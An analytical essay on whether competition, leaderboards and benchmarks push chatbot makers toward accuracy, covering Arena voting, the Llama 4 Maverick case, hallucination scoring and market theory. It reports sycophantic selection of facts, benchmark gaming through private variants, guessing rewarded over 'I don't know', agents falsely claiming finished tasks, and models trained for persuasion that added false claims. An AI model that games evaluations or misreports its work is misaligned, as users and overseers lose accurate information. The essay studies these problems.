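Asking a second chatbot helps only if it doesn't share the first one's slant. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, a careful reader of two newspapers recovers the facts because the newspapers address different audiences. Two chatbots that adapt to the same user would leave out similar facts. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes sycophancy as selecting facts in this way. In its experiment, people tried to discover a rule from examples. A sycophantic AI gave them only valid examples but chose ones that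 fit their guess, so they never saw the examples that would have challenged it. A user could avoid this by asking without stored history, or by presenting the opposite view as their own.

Adapting to each user might make the most extreme slant milder, though. In the table of newspaper reports, two rivals printed −2 and 4 to set themselves apart from each other. A chatbot that treats every user as a separate audience does not need to go beyond that user's belief. It would tell someone at −4 that the news was −1 and someone at 4 that it was 3. Both answers are closer to the true figure of 2 than the newspapers' reports were, but neither user would see the other's answer.

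A user's beliefs can also change during the conversation, whereas the news models hold them fixed. In the worked example, a report of R raises the reader's confidence in R from 80% to 94%, so a later report against R would look even less credible. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which repeated validation pushes confidence in a false belief towards certainty, even in a user who reasons correctly about each reply. This happens only if the replies are consistently one-sided. The replies in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were more mixed, and they moderated people's choices more among those who used AI at least weekly.

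### Choosing between two answers

Having people vote between two answers could in principle remove the reward for telling them what they expect. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) apply one reputation model to both news outlets and chatbots. A judge who knows a little about the subject sees two answers to the same question, one from an informed chatbot and one from a chatbot that is guessing. The judge wants to pick the informed one, and training rewards whichever chatbot the judge picks.

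The judge rejects any answer that conflicts with what they know. If neither answer does and the judge picks at random, the guessing chatbot does best with moderate answers, because these are least likely to be rejected. If the judge favours the more extreme of two equally credible answers, moderate guesses lose this advantage, and the informed chatbot does best by telling the truth. Even then, a judge whose own knowledge is off by up to 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 picks the informed chatbot only about 79% of the time.

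This shows that judging by prior knowledge doesn't have to reward slant, but the result depends on judges choosing the less expected of two equally credible answers. That habit is unusual, since the raters Sharma and colleagues studied tended to favour answers that matched the user's beliefs. A company could easily instruct its raters to choose this way. Ordinary users would be harder to persuade, and they usually see only one answer. Hörner and Onuchic also find that a chatbot with the better reputation is more likely to give safe answers when it is guessing, because the judge will tend to pick it as long as its answer is plausible.

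Users may be more willing to reward plain facts if they can ask for them in advance. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *News Customization with AI*, built a news app that used AI to rewrite articles with as much or as little opinion as each reader chose. A significant fraction wanted news aligned with their politics, but most kept choosing less opinionated, more factual versions. An adaptive chatbot could follow that preference as easily as a political one, but users would find it harder to tell whether the factual version had left something out.

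## Leaderboards and benchmarks as signals of quality

People who can't judge a chatbot's accuracy themselves could rely on someone else's tests. A testing organisation can check 1,000 answers once and publish the results, so buyers don't each have to repeat the work. In the earlier example of a market for AI assistants, a trustworthy ranking would let buyers identify the accurate assistant and pay up to $30 for it.

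Like a warranty, a ranking can signal quality, but it can also mislead buyers. It may measure the wrong thing, such as how much people like an answer when buyers want to know whether it is true. Companies may also test many times and publish only their best results.

### How Arena ranks models

The best-known public ranking is Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena then reveals which models wrote the answers. It discards any votes cast after the names appear, according to Contrary Research.

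Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which companies also use to train reward models. On Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

Voters tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers, so Arena can adjust for style. It does this by adding a term for the difference in style between the two answers:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma\,(x_A - x_B)\big)$$

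Here $r$ is a model's score before conversion to Arena's scale, $x$ is a feature such as length, and $\gamma$ is how strongly voters respond to that feature. Suppose model A writes longer answers than model B and wins 60% of their contests. If A would win 55% of contests through its extra length alone, with the answers otherwise equal, the adjustment lowers its expected win rate to about 55%.

Arena corrects other biases in the same way. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two biases in votes from ordinary chats that Arena had converted into contests. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

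These corrections can only remove biases that Arena measures. They also don't reward accuracy, because a false answer can be as long and as neatly formatted as a true one.

### Do voters notice bad citations?

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries for a version of the leaderboard for web-searching chatbots. Citations should make the chatbots' answers easier to check, but a citation helps only if the page it links to supports the claim.

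The researchers had a language model read the cited pages in about 800 of the conversations and decide whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. They added the number of citations of each kind to the Bradley-Terry model. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. With either coefficient, an answer that has more citations of that kind, by a typical margin, would beat an otherwise equal answer about 57% of the time. Voters therefore rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

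This result is a correlation. Answers with more irrelevant citations may have appealed to people for other reasons that the researchers didn't measure, and the model that classified the citations could have made mistakes. But the result fits the CNTI interviews, in which people took citations as a guarantee and rarely clicked on them.

Voters did respond to content. Miroyan and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on the ordinary leaderboard, with citations hidden. Voters significantly preferred the version with search when they were looking up facts, and length had about half as much influence on those questions as on questions overall. However, only 19% of questions on the search leaderboard were requests to look up facts.

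Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, a voter chose an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the rectangular pan is almost twice as large. Surge sells data labelled by people it pays, so it has a commercial interest in discrediting free votes. In a check of 100 Search Arena votes, experts agreed with the voters 68% of the time, excluding ties. That is better than chance, but wrong answers could still often win.

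### The Llama 4 Maverick case

In April 2025 Meta released the Llama 4 family of models. A version of one of them, Maverick, ranked second on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled that version experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they could download. When they tried the public version, they found it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen.

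In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organisers described the ranked version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of that version's contests, promised to rank the public version as well and changed their rules.

As an example of the customised version's style, Surge AI cites the model's reply to a user who asked what time it was. The reply contained bulleted options, bold text and emojis but didn't answer the question, although a chatbot without a clock could say in one sentence that it doesn't know the time.

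The ranking misled buyers both because Meta had tuned the ranked model for popularity and because buyers couldn't get that model.

### Picking the best of 27

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. Providers saw the scores of their private variants and didn't have to publish them. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena, though others came from universities and a research institute.

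Testing many variants raises the best score even if all of them are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. Statisticians measure this luck with the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. A single variant has only a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors above its true level. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one of them does so is 46%. If the errors follow a normal distribution with density $\varphi$ and cumulative probability $\Phi$, the best of $N$ equally good variants will on average exceed its true level by

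$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

standard errors. For $N = 27$ this is almost exactly 2. With $n$ votes and evenly matched opponents, one standard error is roughly $347/\sqrt{n}$ points on Arena's scale, which gives these average gains from luck alone:

| Variants tested | Gain in standard errors | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
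| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues submitted the same small model to the real leaderboard twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

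LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It correctly points out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so chance could explain the difference between their scores. Two identical models with margins of error that wide would differ by about 12 points on average. But LMArena's point doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose which score to publish gains from chance differences.

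LMArena's organisers had a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had run a simulation in which testing more variants raised the best score by as much as 100 points, and LMArena replied that this figure depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. The organisers estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table. They added that the gain disappears as new votes arrive, since the chosen variant's luck in the early votes should not carry over to later ones.

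Testing many variants also helps find the one voters really like best, and new votes don't remove that benefit. If the true scores of 27 variants vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 1,000 votes, the best measured score will be about 46 points above the average variant. Around 11 of those points are luck and will fade, but the other 35 are real popularity.

The organisers see nothing wrong with that. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes helping a company choose its best model as part of a benchmark's job. The Decoder quotes them: if testing "helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". I think they are right if voters can recognise what they want. But if voters reward irrelevant citations, a company that picks the most popular of 27 variants is partly selecting for impressive-looking citations, even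 if nobody trained the model to produce them.

### Unequal access to the votes

Companies whose models appear more often also collect more of Arena's questions and votes, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. The questions are also partly predictable, since 7.3% of those asked in December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

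To see how useful this data is, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Contests won on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
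|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while knowledge stayed about the same or fell slightly. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the leaderboard itself. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's rankings correlate very closely with Arena's.

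The organisers also rejected the charge of favouritism. They said that any provider could test as many variants as Arena had room for, that the policy had been public since March 2024, and that large companies submit more models because they build more. They gave the best models extra contests to make the site more pleasant to use.

### Arena in late 2026

Arena is now a large business. It says it has more than 10 million monthly users, who have cast over 82 million votes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that revenue from its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million a year by June and that every major lab uses the leaderboard. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

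If the labs also buy evaluations, Arena depends financially on companies whose models it ranks. That doesn't show that payments affect scores. Anyone can recalculate the rankings from the data Arena releases, but it releases only a fraction of what it collects.

Arena has changed some of its rules since the Maverick case. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a company that wants an early score for an unreleased model to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. Arena removes the model if the public version differs. Scores based on pre-release votes count as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which corrects for most of the luck in the early scores. Arena also publishes a list of retired models and shows the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, so readers can see when two models are effectively tied.

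Companies may still test several variants privately on Arena and withdraw the ones they don't like. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and allowing perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena also continues to give companies conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models.

The biggest change is that Arena no longer relies on votes alone. It has labelled more than two million factual claims from its users' conversations as true or not. Arena found that answers on its main text leaderboard contained five claims on average, and that 87% of claims were true. If errors were spread randomly, about half of the answers with five claims would contain at least one untrue claim ($1 - 0.87^5$). In practice, errors probably cluster in certain answers, so the share would be lower.

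Arena can now count factuality towards a model's score, with a default weight of 25%. Arena says this makes it practically impossible for an unfactual model to rank first. That may be optimistic, because if the score is a simple weighted average of two parts on the same scale, a model 30 points behind on factuality can make up for it by being 10 points ahead on votes.

Users also have to turn this ranking on. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* tells them to open the filters, click on "Corrections" and select "Factuality". A buyer who just visits the leaderboard to see which model is ahead won't see the factuality ranking.

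Arena has started ranking AI agents by what happens while people use them. One score originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score well, and one that got things right the first time earned no credit. Arena changed the score in September 2026 to count every turn it could judge. In October it added an Alignment Index, which covers problems such as agents falsely claiming to have finished a task. The index is closer to a measure of honesty than asking users whether they liked the answer.

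### Why tests reward guessing

A benchmark is usually a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that doesn't depend on users' votes. If the scorer has a reliable answer key, a confident tone can't hide an error. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, argues that most benchmarks have another flaw.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so if a benchmark awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, guessing scores higher on average than saying "I don't know".

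Two hypothetical models have each learned the answers to 50 of 100 questions. On the other 50, the cautious model outputs "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 10 right and 40 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 |
| 1 | 50 | 20 |
| 3 | 50 | −60 |

If false answers carry no penalty, the model that produced 40 of them ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its criteria could place an honest "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains false statements.

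Their solution is to state a confidence threshold, $t$, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with a probability $p$ of being right should answer only if it expects to score more than zero:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad p > t$$

A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, 75% a penalty of 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and 90% a penalty of 9.

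Stating the threshold matters because people need different levels of caution. Someone naming a character in a story may welcome a guess, but someone checking a drug dose won't. If a test hides the threshold, a model has to use one level of caution, and the ranking depends on the threshold the test designer chose. Stating it lets a single model adjust its caution and do well at every threshold.

Kalai and colleagues want this rule added to existing benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would leave all the others rewarding guesses. A company that cares about its position on ten leaderboards would be reluctant to lose points on nine of them to do well on one.

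Scoring rules affect models most directly when companies use them in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that training models to reason with right-or-wrong rewards often makes their confidence less reliable and increases wrong answers on other kinds of question. The researchers instead had models state their confidence and rewarded them for judging it well, which improved both their accuracy and the reliability of their confidence.

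*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how this method is related to the threshold rule. Averaging a rescaled version of the rule over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives the reward

$$R = c - (p - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $p$ is now the confidence that the model states. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence costs 0.81, while the same answer with 20% confidence costs only 0.04. Overstating or understating confidence lowers the expected reward, so a model does best by reporting its true chance of being right.

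Accuracy benchmarks only work for questions with checkable answers, so they can't show how a chatbot should respond to someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly.

### Tests that penalise wrong answers

A few prominent benchmarks do count wrong answers separately from unanswered questions. Early in 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis added one of these, AA-Omniscience, to its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into a single score. AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for each wrong answer. It also reports a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly.

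Two leading models of the time show how much the penalty matters. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%, while Claude Opus 4.5 managed 43% and 58%. From these figures one can work out how they would rank under different penalties:

| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54% | 43% |
| Wrong | 40.5% | 33.1% |
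| Declined | 5.5% | 23.9% |
| Score with no penalty | 54 | 43 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 13.5 | 9.9 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −67.5 | −56.3 |

Gemini leads until the penalty reaches about 1.5, equivalent to a confidence threshold of 60%. For a user who wants answers only when the model is at least 75% sure, Claude does better, though a model that declined every question would beat both. The last row is a little unfair to both models, because their instructions didn't specify the penalty of 3, and they might have declined more often if it had been included.

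A Google factuality benchmark reports how often models hedge. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that Google's own model ranked first when the benchmark was published, though that doesn't by itself make the result wrong.

Developers use some of these measures. OpenAI counts factual errors when it tests new models, and Google built its own benchmark. But hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community", according to the 2025 AI Index report, which Kalai and colleagues quote. It is even less clear how many buyers look at them. A buyer who sees only a combined score like the Intelligence Index can't tell how often a model makes things up, because a strong result in coding can offset a high hallucination rate. Even a buyer who looks at AA-Omniscience itself has to know which number to read. Of these two models,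 Google's gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, so both companies could truthfully have advertised a lead.

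## Competition and the users a firm might lose

Users who can't make sense of a benchmark can still leave a chatbot that disappoints them. The threat of losing them could make companies improve accuracy if four things are true:

1. Users can compare chatbots and tell which is more accurate.
2. They can switch to the better one at little cost.
3. A more accurate rival exists.
4. Their custom is worth more to the company than the accuracy they want would cost.

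### Comparing and switching

Trying another chatbot is easy, and many people do. Awan, Munaf and Noor's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed people in late 2025, mostly through technology forums. Of 170 active users, 82.4% had used at least two chatbots in the past six months, and 52.9% had used at least three. *LLMartini* (2025) reports that 93% of 383 people, whose average age was 24, used two or more models concurrently. The share of all users who use several chatbots is probably much lower, since these samples were mostly technical or young.

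Awan and colleagues conclude that users can switch chatbots very easily. But people can also add a second chatbot without giving up the first. Apptopia, an app analytics firm, compared the 30 days before and after people downloaded a second chatbot app. In all but one of the combinations it examined, people spent more time in the first app after the download. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, whose time in ChatGPT fell by 13.5%. People may download a second app because they have started using AI more, which would explain much of the increase. Still, a company's usage could grow even while its users take their hardest questions to a more accurate rival.

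ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in early 2026, according to Fortune (2026), while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. Accuracy may have played a part, but most of the known reasons are unrelated to it. The American Bazaar reports that many people uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI signed a contract with the US Department of Defense, and that Gemini benefited from its integration with Google's other products.

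Leaving a chatbot altogether is harder than trying another. A chatbot that remembers past conversations can use them to tailor its answers, while a new one lacks that history. Some of CNTI's interviewees gave this as a reason to stay. Long-standing users lose the most by switching, and they also have the most experience of the chatbot's mistakes. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those who came to it from a competitor. Habit could explain the difference, but people who have already left one chatbot may also be harder to please.

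The argument that competition rewards accuracy is weakest where it relies on users to compare how accurate products are. eMarketer's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* describes a YouGov survey in which American users named ChatGPT and Gemini as the most accurate chatbots, followed by Claude. ChatGPT and Gemini were also the two they liked best. Users may have picked the most accurate products, or assumed that the products they liked were accurate.

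Whether an accurate rival exists depends on what the user wants. Claude Opus 4.5 made up fewer answers than Gemini 3 Pro Preview but also got fewer right. None of the models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested would have suited a user who wanted a chatbot that didn't lean towards their own view.

### What a free user is worth

Most people use chatbots without paying, so companies increasingly earn money from these users through advertising. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported in August that ChatGPT's advertisements were bringing in $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after launch. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so that is less than $1 per user per year, though somewhat more for each user who sees advertisements. A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year.

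At these rates, even a cheap improvement can cost more than the company earns from a free user. Suppose that checking sources adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each answer. Someone who asks three questions a day would cost the company an extra $1.10 a year. This year's revenue alone wouldn't justify that, but the company might still pay for it because some free users later subscribe and advertising revenue is growing.

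Advertising also makes long conversations more valuable. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several messages, and advertisers bid for the space in an auction. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that this happens separately from the system that writes the replies. The separation should make it harder for advertisers to influence an answer, but a longer conversation still gives OpenAI more chances to show ads. A user who sends three more messages to correct a mistake could therefore bring in more revenue than one who got the right answer immediately, unless the mistakes drive the user away.

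### Spence's marginal user

Even when every user pays, a company may have little reason to give most of them the quality they want. In 1975 the economist Michael Spence studied a monopoly that chooses both the price and the quality of its product. He argued that prices can't reflect how much quality is worth to anyone except the marginal user, who would leave if the product became slightly worse or more expensive.

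Let $P(x,q)$ be the highest price at which $x$ people will subscribe to a chatbot of quality $q$. This is what the chatbot is worth to the marginal user. Let $C(x,q)$ be the cost of supplying it. The company's profit is $xP(x,q) - C(x,q)$, so for a given number of users it raises quality until

$$x\,\frac{\partial P(x,q)}{\partial q} = \frac{\partial C(x,q)}{\partial q}$$

The total benefit to society is what the chatbot is worth to all its users, minus the cost. It is greatest when

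$$\int_0^x \frac{\partial P(v,q)}{\partial q}\,dv = \frac{\partial C(x,q)}{\partial q}$$

Dividing both conditions by $x$ shows that the company compares the cost per user with what better quality is worth to the marginal user, while welfare depends on what it is worth to the average user.

Suppose 100 people pay $20 a month for a chatbot. Eighty are settled users who value accuracy, and the chatbot is worth $23 a month to each of them. The other 20 are undecided users who choose mainly by tone, and it is worth exactly $20 a month to each of them. The company is considering two improvements, each costing $100 a month.

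| | Worth to each settled user | Worth to each undecided user | Total worth to users | Extra revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better accuracy | $3 | $0.50 | $250 | $50 |
| Nicer tone | $0 | $2 | $40 | $200 |

If the company raises its price by more than the undecided users will pay, it will lose them. It could charge only $0.50 more for better accuracy and would lose money, although the improvement is worth two and a half times its cost to users. It can charge $2 more for the nicer tone and make a profit, although the tone is worth less to users than it costs. The settled users now pay $22 for a chatbot that is no better for them, and they stay because it is still worth $23 to them. The company could instead give up on the undecided users and sell the more accurate chatbot to the other 80 for $26, but it would take in $2,080 a month instead of $2,200.

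Charging separately for accuracy would solve the problem. If the company sold it as a $3 option, the settled users would bring in $240, more than the accuracy costs to provide. But these users would have to believe that the option gives more accurate answers, which is difficult if they can't check them.

The bias can also favour accuracy. If the undecided users are the ones who care most about accuracy, the company will supply more of it than the average user would pay for. The non-users who told Pew Research Center that they distrusted chatbots' accuracy could be among these undecided users. But few non-users expected to start using chatbots soon, so they may be too unlikely to join to influence companies.

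Spence analysed a monopoly, but the same reasoning applies to a company with competitors if most of its users wouldn't leave over small differences in quality. It also applies to free products, where companies count visits instead of payments. In an A/B test of return rates, people who would come back to either version add nothing to the difference between the groups, however much better one version serves them.

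### Choosing a bundle

Users can't choose accuracy separately from everything else a chatbot offers. Awan and colleagues asked about nine possible reasons for choosing a chatbot, including value for money, speed, interface and word of mouth. Accuracy was not a separate item, though "answer quality" presumably covers it. People were drawn to ChatGPT by its interface, to Claude by its answer quality, to DeepSeek by word of mouth and to Grok by its content policy.

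Users choose a chatbot together with its other features, so their choice can hide a preference for accuracy. Suppose a user values one chatbot's greater accuracy at $2 a month, but values having its rival built into their phone at $3. They choose the rival, and its maker could reduce its accuracy by up to another $1 a month in value to the user before losing them. Such conveniences may matter in practice. eMarketer's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* notes that several of ChatGPT's competitors can reach people through their own search engines, operating systems and office software.

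A company could find out how much accuracy matters to users by running an A/B test of two versions that differ only in accuracy. But it would learn only about errors that users notice before the test ends.

### When competing biases cancel out

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful theory. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, they show that a user can do well even if no company shares the user's interests, as long as the companies' biases differ in the right way.

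One of their examples is a doctor who consults chatbots made by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get better but also wants to sell its own drug. Here is a version with invented numbers, for a patient who would do better on drug A:

| | Doctor prescribes A | Doctor prescribes B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 10 | 8 |
| Value to the maker of A | 14 | 8 |
| Value to the maker of B | 10 | 12 |
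| Average of the two companies | 12 | 10 |

The maker of B would prefer the wrong drug. But the two sales motives cancel out, so the average of the companies' interests is always the patient's benefit plus 2.

Suppose that half of all patients need each drug, and the maker of B offers a chatbot that always recommends B. Patients get an average benefit of 9. The maker of A can win the doctor over with an honest chatbot, which raises the average benefit to 10. The switch also raises the value to the maker of A from 9 to 12, since half of the patients now get its drug. More generally, if the user does worse than they would with an honest chatbot, at least one company gains by offering one.

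The match doesn't have to be exact, and the companies can have different weights. If $u$ is the user's interest and $U_i$ is company $i$'s, the condition is

$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i + c - u\right| \le \varepsilon$$

for every possible action and state of the world. The weights $w_i$ can't be negative and add up to 1, and $c$ is a constant. In the simplest version of the theory, the user then does at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than with a chatbot that fully shares their interests.

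To get this benefit, the user has to work out how well each chatbot would serve them across all the questions they might ask, and then use only the best one. An employer that tests several chatbots before signing a contract might come close. In other versions, the user consults all the chatbots and must either know how each one tends to answer and draw the right conclusions, or report honestly at each step how good every option looks to them. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are demanding.

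The companies also have to respond to each other. In one example, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose interests add up exactly to the judge's. If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing and the defence reveals only enough to win some acquittals. The judge is then right two thirds of the time, which is no better than convicting everyone.

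Biases that all companies share don't cancel out. Suppose both drug companies also gain 4 whenever the doctor keeps chatting. Every weighted average of their interests contains the full 4, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 2 and the guarantee allows a loss of 4, twice the difference between the right drug and the wrong one. Chatbot companies that all profit from more use share such a bias, and competition between them may not remove it.

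*Emergent Alignment via Competition* tests experimentally whether a suitable mix of interests exists. The researchers gave a language model 100 differently worded instructions for judging ethical scenarios, and another 100 for rating films. The best weighted mix of the resulting judgments had about 52% less squared error on ethics than the judgments from the best single instruction, and over 70% less on films. A simple average did poorly, so the weights mattered. The results show that differently flawed judgments can be combined into a good one, but they are little evidence about the commercial interests of real companies.

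### Personalised chatbots

In a follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to many users with different interests. They find that competition can work better when companies give each user a different model.

Suppose there are two companies and two users, Ann and Ben. The first company would like Ann to be well informed but cares more about keeping Ben uninformed. The second company has the same preferences with Ann and Ben swapped. If each company has to offer everyone the same model, both may prefer to reveal nothing, in which case neither user learns anything. If they can personalise their models, the first company informs Ann and the second informs Ben.

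Under the theory's conditions, every user of personalised models does nearly as well as they would with a model that fully shares their interests and knows everything the companies collectively know. This remains true for existing users if someone with unusual preferences joins the market. With a single model for everyone, a new user can leave the others worse off.

This seems to contradict the earlier argument that a chatbot which tailors its answers can tell each user what they already believe, but the two differ in what users can judge. In the theory, users correctly work out which model will serve them best, so tailoring helps a company only if it makes the answers more useful. If users instead judge answers by their own beliefs, a company can use tailoring to flatter each of them separately.

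### When sellers exaggerate

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, assume less about what users know. In their model, an AI agent asks several platforms for a recommendation and picks one for its user. Each platform can exaggerate how well its item fits the request, and the agent learns how well an item fits only if the user tries it.

If the agent believes every description, all the platforms can end up claiming a perfect match. The agent then has to choose at random, and the user may do worse than if they had stayed with one good platform.

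An agent that remembers past exaggeration can do better. Suppose two platforms each claim a score of 1, but the user's experience shows that the first platform's items are worth 0.6 and the second's 0.8. The agent subtracts 0.4 from the first platform's claims and 0.2 from the second's, and usually picks the second. Neither platform has to become honest for this to work, but it works less well if a platform keeps changing how much it exaggerates.

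The agent needs more experience because it must keep a separate record for each platform. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which a user leaves a familiar platform for a larger market that contains one excellent platform and many worthless ones. If there are 32 platforms and the familiar one is worth 0.5, the user averages less than 0.1 over the first 16 tries. The experience needed to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms.

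In a simulated market where platforms learned how much to exaggerate, users were worse off after 64 rounds than if they had stayed with their original platform. By 4,096 rounds they had gained an average of 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1, but about a third of them were still worse off. Someone making three requests a day would need almost four years to reach that point. In markets built from Amazon product data, checking credibility reduced the harm from exaggeration, but the researchers couldn't establish whether users were better or worse off than with their original platform.

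The model is about recommendations, but chatbot users face a similar problem when they choose whose answers to trust. The model assumes that users learn exactly how good an item is as soon as they try it, whereas chatbot users usually learn less from experience.

### Models trained to win an audience

Competition can also reward false claims directly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and posts from news articles.

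GPT-4o mini simulated the audiences by playing 20 characters, who read two competing messages and chose one. Training then made the model being trained more likely to write messages like the winner. In the more successful of two training methods, the model also learned to predict what the characters thought of each message. GPT-4o then checked the messages against the original material.

The table gives the results for this method. The gain is how far above 50% the trained model scored against its untrained version.

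| | Gain in win rate | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which wasn't in the product description. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

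El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation on social media for Qwen. That is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, which is still substantial. In sales, though, the increase is only three or four more misleading pitches out of 1,024. Their summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% increased misrepresentation by 5.7%.

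The pattern also has exceptions. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less false. When the researchers described the simulated audience by age, education and income instead of by biography, misrepresentation in sales still rose, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average.

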